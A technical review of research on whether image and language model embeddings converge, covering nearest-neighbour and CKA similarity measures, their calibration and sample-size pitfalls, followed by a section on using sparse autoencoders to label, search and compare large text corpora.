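Koepke and colleagues then checked whether the score would fall for any pair of models as the gallery grew. For the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size. For two sizes of DINOv2, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores for pairs of the same modality fell at most twofold, while the image-text score fell fiftyfold over the same range. The image-text score also fell with other models, with layers chosen anew at each gallery size, and with captions of about 500 words that another AI model had written for the Wikipedia pictures. The longer captions raised the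 scores, but they still fell as the gallery grew.

The gallery of 15 million differed in source as well as size, which makes that figure harder to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using nested sets from one source, COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median image-text score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

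Doubling the set cut the image-text score by about 33% and the score for pairs of image models by about 14%. It barely changed the score for copies of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4% when the neighbours made up the same share of the set. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the fall at fixed k to a change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region of a denser set. Koepke and colleagues agree that a fixed k tests finer detail as the set grows, but they think anyone who claims full convergence has to explain that detail.

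Koepke and colleagues found similar results on a smaller scale when they compared a language model with a video model and an audio model, using galleries of up to 100,000 clips each. As the galleries grew, the scores fell at fixed k but stayed stable at k = n/100. Stronger language models had slightly higher scores with the video model, but not with the audio model. Koepke and colleagues suggest this may be because the audio captions are very short.

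### When one picture has many captions

The 1,024-item test gives every picture exactly one caption, unlike real collections. Before Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from the Wikipedia data, 24.6% of the images had more than one caption and 7.1% of the captions belonged to more than one image.

A test of the effect used a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real picture. The score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 with more pictures per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 with more captions per picture. The score also fell on real Wikipedia data.

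Most of this fall comes from how the score works. If a prompt has 12 pictures, the nearest neighbours of one picture are likely to be the other 11. The prompt exists only once, so its nearest neighbours must be other prompts. The lists then differ even if both models organise the scenes in the same way. CKA, measured on the same embeddings, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added, and between 0.47 and 0.50 for captions. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as a limitation of the test. In a comparison of models on a product catalogue or a news archive, the number of pictures per text can change the score tenfold even if the models stay the same.

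### Scores that rise with the size of the model

Small samples cause a different problem for CKA, which is that they inflate the score between unrelated models. If two models produce independent random vectors of d numbers each, their CKA on n items is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. With a million items and 768 numbers, it is below 0.001. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, which vary mostly along fewer directions than they have numbers, but a wide model can still look well aligned because the sample is small.

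*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that both this effect of width and the depth of the models had distorted earlier comparisons. A network computes a vector at each of its layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more.

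To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest, exactly as in the real comparison. After 200 shuffles, they take a threshold τ that about 95% of the results do not exceed, and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

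A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60 = 0.17. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues calibrated similarity scores for 204 pairs of image and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. With k neighbours and n items, that score's chance level is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 whatever the width of the model, so calibration has little to remove. They concluded that models are converging on which items are near which others, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

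Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and after shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers where the chance level is highest. As models get larger, the threshold can therefore rise faster than the real score. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in CKA had the same direction before and after calibration in all four model families they tested.

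Some of those families had only three model sizes, too few to establish a trend within a family. In one family, scaling the vectors in another common way reversed the trends in both CKA and the neighbour score. The evidence does not settle whether the overall geometry of image and text models is converging, and a thousand items is a poor sample for testing this with CKA.

### How local is the agreement?

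Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that survives calibration as local. Koepke and colleagues object that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection. In a corpus of a billion items, the nearest 1% is 10 million, which might include most of the vehicles. On this view, the surviving agreement is about broad categories.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the word "local" for another reason. They argue that earlier studies compared local lists of neighbours with global distances, and so changed both the scale and the type of measure. To measure global structure without comparing distances, they used a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all the items with the least total length. After calibration, the share of links that two models' trees had in common also rose with the models'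 ability. They concluded that models are converging on which items are related, both locally and globally.

They then gave each common link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths, scaled to each model's typical distances, and τ sets the tolerance. The trend weakened as they tightened the tolerance from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The strict versions of the test require nearly identical distances, so failing them does not mean that the models' distances are unrelated.

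The claim about global structure is weaker than it looks. Barring ties, a minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the common links for image-text pairs were of this kind, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours at k = 1. The other common links were more frequent than chance for nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links rose with model size.

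Koepke and colleagues have more direct evidence on broad and fine agreement. They used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with generated captions of about 500 words. They ranked all the distances between items in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions along which each model's embeddings varied most, and 0.55 when they used every direction. Models of the same modality agreed on the other directions, so those directions contain more than noise. Image and text models each appear to organise fine detail consistently, but in different ways.

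### Captions as noisy measurements

Part of the disagreement between image and text models comes from the captions. Two people describing the same photograph may mention different things, and a language model's embedding reflects the wording as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy measurement, in the way that psychologists treat one sitting of a test. If the noise in the captions is unrelated to any noise in the images, then

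observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Corrected CKA is the value that CKA would approach if each picture had an unlimited number of captions to average. The correction uses two reliabilities, one for text and one for images, each between 0 and 1. The text reliability can be estimated from how much the embeddings of two captions for the same picture vary together across the collection. On COCO, the raw CKA between DINOv2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter language model Pythia was 0.407. The text reliability was 0.606, and the image reliability was 1 because every model saw the same picture. Dividing the raw CKA by the text reliability gives a corrected value of 0.407/0.606 = 0.672.

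The correction can change which model comes first. On 5,000 video clips, a sentence-embedding model with 22 million parameters had a higher raw CKA than Pythia (0.268 compared with 0.171), but a lower CKA after correction (0.516 compared with 0.546). Its raw score was higher mainly because its embeddings depended less on the wording. For these clips, Kutlu also used two captions to predict the CKA from averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions, with an average error of at most 0.004. A similar test on COCO did not reach the precision Kutlu had set in advance.

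Averaging captions also raised the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For Pythia at k = 10, averaging five captions instead of using one raised the score from 0.118 to 0.211 on COCO, and averaging 20 raised it from 0.038 to 0.154 on the video clips. Some of the low agreement in earlier work therefore came from the data.

Kutlu's results also complicate comparisons between models of the same modality. When two language models are given the same caption, both embeddings reflect its wording as well as its meaning. On COCO, the median CKA between language models was 0.574 when they received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different captions of the same picture. Koepke and colleagues' control language models also received identical captions, which probably made their agreement look stronger and more stable than it would in a fair comparison. Kutlu did not repeat the test with millions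 of items, so we don't know how much of this difference would remain at that scale.

Whether stronger language models match image models more closely also depends on the quality of the captions. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia captions. Newer models did not continue the upward trend between test scores and alignment on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, although they partly did on two tests closer to plain text prediction. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models on datasets with different captions. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its alignment with an image model was 0.46 on Wikipedia and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, careful captions written by people. Cutting the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their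 length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean and informative captions seem to matter more than long ones.

Herbst and colleagues also show what counts as a high score. On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, whose image and text halves were trained together. Models of the same modality scored around 0.5. But all these comparisons used 1,024 items and k = 10, so they covered the nearest 1% of items. The trend they recovered may be real without extending to the closest few neighbours in a large corpus. When Koepke and colleagues used a million Wikipedia items, the upward trend disappeared at k = 10 and came back at k = n/100, which is again the nearest 1%.

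### Search errors and hubs

Shortcuts that make a large search practical, such as approximate indexes, miss some true neighbours, so an item's measured neighbours can change as a corpus grows. If two models' indexes each have a recall of 99% and miss items independently, about 98% of the common neighbours remain (0.99²), and a true overlap score of 0.50 becomes about 0.49. At a recall of 80%, only 64% remain and the score drops to 0.32. If the two indexes tend to miss the same items, the average loss is smaller, but those items disappear from the comparison.

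Compressing embeddings, for example by storing each number in one byte instead of four or keeping only the first few hundred numbers of each vector, shifts every similarity slightly. These shifts are more likely to reorder an item's nearest neighbours in a larger corpus, where the neighbours' similarities are closer together. In Koepke and colleagues' measurements for DINOv2, the average cosine similarity at k = 1 exceeded that at k = 10 by 0.08 in the gallery of 1,024 and by only 0.02 in the gallery of a million. A compression error that leaves the list of neighbours unchanged in a small test can therefore change it in a large one. The compressed embeddings may still score well on search tasks, since a search can succeed with a different set of relevant results.

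Running an exact search with the original vectors for a sample of queries measures both errors. For 1,000 queries and a billion items, this takes 10¹² comparisons, or about 17 minutes at a billion per second. Reading the vectors from disk would take longer. The everyday system's recall for that corpus is the share of true neighbours it returns, and breaking recall down by type of item shows which kinds the system tends to miss.

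The other effect is hubness, the tendency of a few items to be neighbours of very many others. Each item has a list of its k nearest neighbours, so the average item appears in exactly k lists, but some appear in none and others in thousands. For embeddings of length one, the average similarity between an item x and the whole corpus is the dot product x·μ, where μ is the average embedding. An item that points in roughly the same direction as μ therefore has an advantage in every search. In 768 dimensions, an advantage of 0.1 is more than twice the typical cosine between random directions. Such an item will seldom displace a near-duplicate, but it can appear in the lists of many items that have no close matches.

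Small samples are a poor guide to hubs, the items that appear in many other items' nearest-neighbor lists. In a sample of 1,024, an item can appear in at most 1,023 of these lists, while in a corpus of a billion it could appear in millions. If only one item in a million is a hub, the sample will almost certainly contain none.

Hubs can also inflate the mutual nearest-neighbour score. A vague picture with a vague caption may be a hub in both models, and then it appears in both lists for many unrelated queries. Shuffling the captions does not reveal this, because it also separates the hub's picture from its caption, and the chance level stays at k/(n − 1). A better check leaves the gallery intact and compares the image neighbours of one query with the text neighbours of another, randomly chosen query. Without common hubs, the average overlap will be about k/n. If N₁(x) and N₂(x) are the numbers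 of lists in which item x appears in the two models, the expected overlap is

Σₓ N₁(x)·N₂(x) / (k·n²)

The problem grows when the same items are hubs in both models. Subtracting the average embedding before searching for neighbours may reduce it, but can also change the neighbours of ordinary items.

### Using a sample to describe a corpus

A random sample can stand in for a corpus when the measurement concerns a fixed share of the items. To estimate how far two models agree on the nearest 1% of a billion items, one can compare each query's ten nearest neighbours in a random sample of 1,000 instead of its 10 million nearest in the corpus. Ten neighbours in a sample of m items correspond to a share of 10/m. Even in a sample of a million, that share is one item in 100,000, which is 1,000 times larger than the share that ten neighbours make up in a corpus of a billion.

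| Quantity | Can a random sample estimate it? | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbour overlap at a fixed share, such as 1% | Yes, if the sample gives about ten neighbours or more | Sample size, k, captions per picture |
| Neighbour overlap at a fixed k | No, the queries can be a sample but the gallery must be the whole corpus | Gallery size, k, recall |
| Raw CKA | Only if the sample is much larger than the number of dimensions | Sample size, dimensions, choice of layers |
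| Debiased CKA | Yes, for broad structure | Preparation of the vectors, choice of layers |
| Number of lists in which an item appears | No | Corpus size, k |

Debiased CKA averages zero for randomly matched items at any sample size. A formula from Shi and colleagues gives a typical chance variation of about 0.001 for 1,024 items. This makes debiased CKA much safer than raw CKA for small samples, but it still mainly reflects the directions along which the embeddings vary most and may miss disagreements over fine detail.

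A sample of queries is enough to estimate overlap at a fixed k, as long as the search covers every item. With 1,024 randomly chosen queries and a true score of 0.008, the standard error is at most about 0.003, so the estimate would be rough but clearly different from 0.135. Rare kinds of query need their own sample.

Extrapolating from small galleries is much less reliable. If the score in Koepke and colleagues' data declined at the rate Shi and colleagues found on COCO, it would fall from 0.135 with 1,024 items to about 0.0006 with 15 million. Koepke and colleagues measured 0.008, about 14 times as much. The two studies used different pictures, captions and models, and near-duplicates left in the data may have raised the measured score.

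## Can sparse autoencoders turn a corpus into readable features?

Clustering puts each document in a single group. A letter about an insured ship lost in a storm must go under shipping, weather or insurance, even though it belongs under all three. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, can record all three topics. Researchers call the directions features and the full set a dictionary. The corpus becomes a table with one row per document and one column per feature, and an analyst can count, compare or filter the columns.

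### From a vector to a few features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and a sparsity rule sets all but the highest scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature by its score and adds the results to rebuild the vector. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, use a common version with a rule called TopK:

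u = W_enc(x − b) + c

z = TopK(u)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is an embedding of d numbers, and b is a vector that starts out near the middle of the training data. The matrix W_enc and the offsets c turn x − b into m scores, where m is much larger than d. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest, and any negative scores, to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts b, c, W_enc and W_dec to minimise the average squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², without using any concept labels.

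Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction |
| --- | --- |
| Ships | (1, 0, 0) |
| Storms | (0, 1, 0) |
| Law | (0, 0, 1) |
| Insurance | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

For simplicity, let b and c be zero and let each score be the dot product of the embedding and the feature's direction. A letter about an insured ship has the embedding (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Its scores are 0.8 for ships, 0.36 for storms, 0.48 for law and 0.6 for insurance. With k = 2, the SAE keeps ships and insurance and rebuilds 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), which is the original embedding. The scores for storms and law are only interference, because the insurance direction overlaps with both. With k = 1, the SAE would keep only ships, and the squared error would be 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36.

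TopK can also pick the wrong features. The embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) mixes ships and law, and its feature scores are 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.64. The SAE keeps the two highest, law and insurance, and drops ships, giving a squared error of 0.77. Training reduces such mistakes by adjusting the feature directions and letting the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's.

Some features may never activate, which wastes space in the dictionary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a second loss that trains these dead features to account for the error left by the others. None of the paper's finished SAEs had dead features.

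### How features get their labels

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, O'Neill and colleagues show a language model the five documents that activate the feature most strongly and some random documents that do not activate it, then ask what the first group has in common that the second lacks. The answer becomes the feature's label. To test it, a cheaper model is given the label and six documents, one at a time, three of which activate the feature. It rates its confidence that each document activates the feature, from −1 to 1. The typical correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was actually active was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy papers, depending on the SAE, and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science papers.

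A feature's label depends on which examples are used to write it. The five texts that activate a feature most strongly may all be about black holes, even if it also activates weakly on many papers about gravity. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2026) therefore uses ten random texts that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and ten that do not. Random examples represent typical uses better, though ten can still miss a rare one.

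People can use such labels to recognise a document. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, gave annotators the labels and strengths of a passage's features and asked them to pick the passage out of ten. The annotators were right 94% of the time over 600 passages. The nine wrong answers were random passages from a broad collection, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. Using ten passages on the same topic would be a harder test.

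### Features of finished embeddings

One way to apply an SAE to a corpus is to train it on the documents' finished embeddings. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues trained separate SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding had 1,536 numbers. The dictionaries were two to nine times that size, and k ranged from 16 to 128.

For a fixed k, the reconstruction error followed a power law in the number of features m:

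error ≈ constant × m^(−α)

The exponent α was between 0.12 and 0.18, so doubling the dictionary cut the error by only 8% to 12%. If the law held far beyond the sizes tested, halving the error would take between 47 and 320 times as many features. Extra computing power brought similarly slow gains, with exponents of 0.11 to 0.16.

A larger dictionary also changes what the features mean. A feature for galaxies in a small SAE might become separate features for spiral galaxies and galaxy clusters in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. O'Neill and colleagues traced it by matching each feature in a larger SAE with the feature in a smaller SAE whose direction had the highest cosine similarity. Some features recurred almost unchanged. Others covered part of what their match had covered, and a few had no real counterpart. A count of "documents about galaxies" can therefore change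 with the size of the dictionary even if the corpus stays the same. (Training the same SAE again from a different random start can also change the features.)

Features within a single SAE can also form a hierarchy. O'Neill and colleagues linked features that often activated on the same abstracts and found families with one broad parent and several narrower children. The children usually activated alongside the parent but seldom alongside one another. An analyst can use these families to move from broad topics to narrow ones, but only 23% to 41% of the features belonged to a family that met the researchers' standard for clear labels.

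Better reconstruction made the features harder to label. The correlations in the labelling test fell as k and the dictionary grew, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest that coarser features are easier to identify. Park and colleagues found a similar trade-off on MS MARCO, a much larger web search test collection with roughly 8.8 million passages. Their dictionary was 32 times as wide as the embeddings, and they used BatchTopK, a variant that limits the total number of active features in a batch of documents, so a complicated passage can have more active features than a simple one.

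| Average active features | Share of variation lost | Search score | Odd one out found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original embedding | 0% | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |

The search score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, counting 0 if that passage is not in the top ten. The last column shows how often a language model could pick out the one passage that did not strongly activate a feature from nine that did, where chance is 10%. With 128 features, the rebuilt embeddings kept 90% of the original search score, but the features were less coherent than with 32.

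An analyst can also search by features, as if they were words. Park and colleagues count the features that a query and a passage share, giving rare features more weight. This method scored 0.368 with up to 65 features per passage, and it helped when the query and passage used different words. For a query about the "womb", it found a passage about the "uterus" through features for uterine anatomy and pregnancy. However, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Latent Terms* that Park and colleagues trained and tested their SAE on the same corpus, and that its search results were still much worse than those of the original embeddings.

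### Explaining a search result

Features can show why two vectors are similar. The dot product of two feature vectors is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution can be read off directly. Bouchacourt and Brison, of the health company Doctolib, give the example of a query about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The feature for "quality of life" had a strength of 0.581 in the query, 0.514 in the passage that ranked first and 0.317 in an irrelevant passage that ranked sixth. It therefore contributed 0.30 to the first passage's score and 0.18 to the irrelevant one's. The feature for kidney stones contributed 0.24 and 0.17.

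The same method can explain why a search fails. One query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd, behind one that mentioned laboratory tests, retinoids and monitoring more explicitly but had a strength of zero for the "infant health" feature.

These explanations are faithful because Bouchacourt and Brison rank documents by their SAE features. The explanations would be less reliable for a system that searches the original embeddings, since that ranking may depend on information the SAE has dropped. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained with a contrastive loss, which pulled the features of medical questions towards those of relevant documents. All their SAEs beat the original embeddings at search on the collection used for training. But because of the contrastive loss, the features partly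 reflect what helps to answer those questions and no longer neutrally describe the original space.

*Xetrieval* (2026) also aims to explain search results. It describes a TopK SAE trained on embeddings of queries, documents and texts that a language model wrote about each document. The generated texts are meant to give the SAE more varied expressions of the same content.

### Features from a reader model

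Jiang and colleagues start from the text instead of a finished embedding. A "reader" language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and an SAE converts the vector the model computes for each token into features. Goodfire trained the SAE on a million chatbot conversations. The same reader can process text from any source, including other language models.

The SAE has 65,536 features, but only 61,521 came with labels, possibly because Goodfire removed many that it considered harmful. Someone checking a corpus for dangerous material might need those features.

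To describe a whole document, Jiang and colleagues take each feature's highest strength on any token. If the feature for dogs has strengths of 0, 5 and 2 on three tokens, the document's value for that feature is 5. This method picks up a property that appears in only one sentence, which the average vector of a long document might lose. It also produces more false positives in long documents. If a feature activates by mistake on one token in 10,000, it will do so in 0.2% of 20-token messages but in 18% of 2,000-token reports.

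Other ways of combining tokens suit other purposes. Clavié and colleagues add up each feature's strengths across tokens and take the square root of the sum, so that a repeated feature counts for more. For search, this worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the token vectors in one turn of a conversation before passing them to the SAE. The resulting features described a text's overall character more completely than features for single tokens.

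A reader's features describe the documents, but not necessarily the embeddings that a company has stored for them. Jiang and colleagues used a simple classifier to try to predict each feature from ordinary embeddings of 10,000 chatbot responses. Some well-labelled features were easy to predict, but others were hard, including references to colours in computer code and phrases that introduce an example. The embeddings may have lost these details, or may encode them in a way that the classifier could not use. An analyst who wants to know what stored embeddings contain therefore needs an SAE or a probe trained on them, though the reader may be the better choice for finding out what the corpus contains.

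### Comparing collections

To compare two collections, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each where a feature is active, subtract one share from the other, and keep the 200 features with the largest differences. A language model relabels those features and turns them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks each hypothesis against every document.

In a test with known answers, the SAE had to recover the genres of film descriptions and the tones of chatbot responses. A judge model gave 1 point for a match and 0.5 for a related property. The top five features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. GPT-5, when asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones, so the SAE had no clear advantage on easy comparisons.

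The SAE did better on a harder comparison, of responses to 1,000 prompts from ten of 2025's leading language models. Its hypotheses described larger differences on average than those from two methods that relied on a language model alone. It found that Grok-4 ended with an open offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than the next model, but one of the language-model methods also found this habit, with almost the same gap. When only two sets of responses were compared, the SAE's hypotheses together covered about as many responses as the other methods' did, or slightly fewer.

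The method used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two models | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without a notice about testing or deployment | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

Jiang and colleagues summarise this as a cost two to eight times lower, but their figures count tokens, and the price of a token varies by model. In the ten-model comparison, the 70-billion-parameter reader processed about two thirds of the SAE's tokens, while the alternatives used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap commercial model. The largest saving comes from reuse, because the reader needs to process each response only once, however many comparisons follow.

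The same counting can also show trends across models. Across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues found that responses increasingly discussed trade-offs. They also noticed that role-play features in the prompt increasingly co-occurred with features for personified objects in the response. To test this, they wrote 185 new role-play prompts, and the newer models personified objects more.

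If each document has a label, such as a rating or the number of clicks on a headline, an SAE can suggest what predicts it. HypotheSAEs, a method Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an SAE on document embeddings, selects the features that best predict the label, and has a language model describe them. The result might be a hypothesis such as "headlines phrased as questions get more clicks". With a large dictionary, some features will seem to predict the label by chance. If none of 10,000 features were related to the label, about 500 would still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate, so the hypotheses need checking on documents not used to find them.

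### Which properties occur together?

An SAE can also suggest connections that nobody thought to look for. The 61,521 labelled features form 61,521 × 61,520 / 2 pairs, or about 1.9 billion. Jiang and colleagues score each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. The score is 1 if the two features occur only together and 0 if they are independent. The method keeps pairs with a high score but dissimilar labels, because features with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", are expected to occur together.

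Suppose 10 documents out of 1,000 are in Croatian, and all of them contain emojis. If no other document has an emoji, the score is log(0.01 / 0.0001) / −log 0.01 = 1. If 90 others also have emojis, the score drops to log(0.01 / 0.001) / −log 0.01 = 0.5, even though every Croatian document still contains them. A cut-off of 0.6, which Jiang and colleagues used for real data, would miss this link. The method is best at finding links between two rare properties.

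In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts among 990 from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. The hidden texts were Croatian texts full of emojis in one trial, baseball rules written in slang in another, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone in a third. The SAE method recovered all three combinations. A language model that read the 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

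The SAE method also worked with 10,000 texts, of which 0.1% to 1% were planted. The language model received the same corpus in ten batches of 1,000. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in every batch but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it detected neither.

However, Jiang and colleagues used keywords such as "emoji" and "Slavic" to pick out the successful pairs from the candidates. An analyst who didn't know about the planted texts would have to recognise the interesting pairs among the others. The dictionary also limits what the method can find. With a smaller reader and about 16,000 features, it recovered none of the combinations, and no feature label mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

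With 1.9 billion pairs, some will score highly by chance. If every feature appeared in ten documents at random in a corpus of 5,000, about 1,300 pairs would share at least three documents and score above 0.6. A larger corpus makes it easier to tell these coincidences from real connections between rare properties. In five million documents, features with the same frequency would appear in 10,000 each, and a typical pair would share about 20 by chance and score near 0.

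In a real dataset of 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that offensive language often appeared with mentions of race, gender or religion. In 5,000 texts from the Pile, question-and-answer formats appeared with software, and biographies with lists of categories. These patterns came from the Stack Exchange forums and Wikipedia, two of the Pile's main sources. When a language model checked the pairs on a sample, it generally confirmed them more often than pairs proposed by a language model or a statistical topic model.

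The most convincing example concerns Tulu-3, an open language model. In 10,000 items from its training data, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers to maths problems ended with "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the sentence. Tulu-3 used it when a problem had several parts and featured a character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model trained without this data, never used the sentence.

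The sentence appeared because Tulu-3's developers had told the model that wrote the training answers to include it, but its spread to programming problems was a new finding. In this case, the researchers also used the pattern in the data to make a prediction about a model, which they then tested.

### Grouping and searching by style

An analyst can also choose which features a clustering method uses. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model was instructed to group them by reasoning style. Clustering on only the 500 SAE features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" produced groups such as solutions that use "first" and "then", and solutions that use "so" and "since".

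Neither the SAE nor ordinary embeddings clustered tweets by their known emotions. An SAE might have many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, so the clustering would separate one kind of sadness from another.

To test search, Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The queries described properties such as "the model's response is repetitive" rather than topics. The system finds features whose labels match the query, uses a language model to rank them, and scores each text by a weighted sum of the features' strengths in that text. The strongest competing method uses a language model to write example phrases, then finds texts whose ordinary embeddings are close to those of the phrases. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

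| Collection | Ordinary embeddings | SAE | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning by a language model | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE was clearly ahead on three collections, roughly level on two and behind on one. The researchers chose the settings of both methods on these same collections, so scores might be lower on new ones. Combining the two methods worked best on all but one collection, which suggests that they find different texts. For the query about repetition, ordinary embeddings returned texts that discuss repetition, while the SAE returned repetitive texts. But the SAE scored 0.11 at finding requests for a story, compared with 0.72 for the other method.

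### What would a larger run cost?

Jiang and colleagues tested their methods on collections of about 1,000 to 10,000 documents, none longer than 2,048 tokens because of a limit in Goodfire's software. Other work on documents has used somewhat larger collections; *Beyond Top Words* (2026), for example, applies an SAE to topic modelling on up to 46,985 documents. Each step of the analysis has different obstacles to reaching a billion documents.

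If the embeddings already exist, running a trained SAE on them takes little compute. For embeddings of 768 numbers and a dictionary of 24,576 features, the encoder needs about 19 million multiplications per document. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could encode a billion documents in about a minute and a half, though reading the embeddings from disk would take about an hour.

A reader model needs about a million times as much computation. A full pass through a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, but the SAE uses activations from layer 50 of Llama's 80, so only about five eighths of the pass is needed. For a billion documents of 500 tokens each, that is 4.4 × 10²² operations, or 30,000 hours on the same chip. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $60,000, which is affordable for a large company. Almost anyone could afford to process a million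 documents, which would cost about $60.

Counting pairs of features is also feasible. The table of 1.9 billion counts takes up 7.6 gigabytes, whatever the size of the corpus. If each document activates 500 features, it adds to about 125,000 counts, and a machine that makes a billion additions per second would need 35 hours for a billion documents. Searching by features needs only one pass over the corpus, or less with an index. The clustering method scales less well because it compares every pair of documents.

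The cost of labelling depends on the size of the dictionary, not the corpus, but it can still deter researchers. *Follow the Features* (2026) used a public dictionary and found that three of its four most important features came without example activations, and one of those had no label. Tools to write new labels existed, but the cost was a notable barrier. People also have to read the labels. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reviewing the 10,000 or more features of a typical SAE is still manual work. At one minute each, 61,521 labels would take one person 128 eight-hour days.

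SAEs have already worked for search over millions of documents. Park and colleagues used them to search 8.8 million passages. In 2026, Clavié and colleagues tested theirs on BEIR, a set of 15 search benchmarks, several with millions of documents. They trained each SAE in under two hours on a single graphics chip, using general web text instead of the collections they searched. For both models that normally use one vector per document, searching by SAE features beat searching by cosine similarity.

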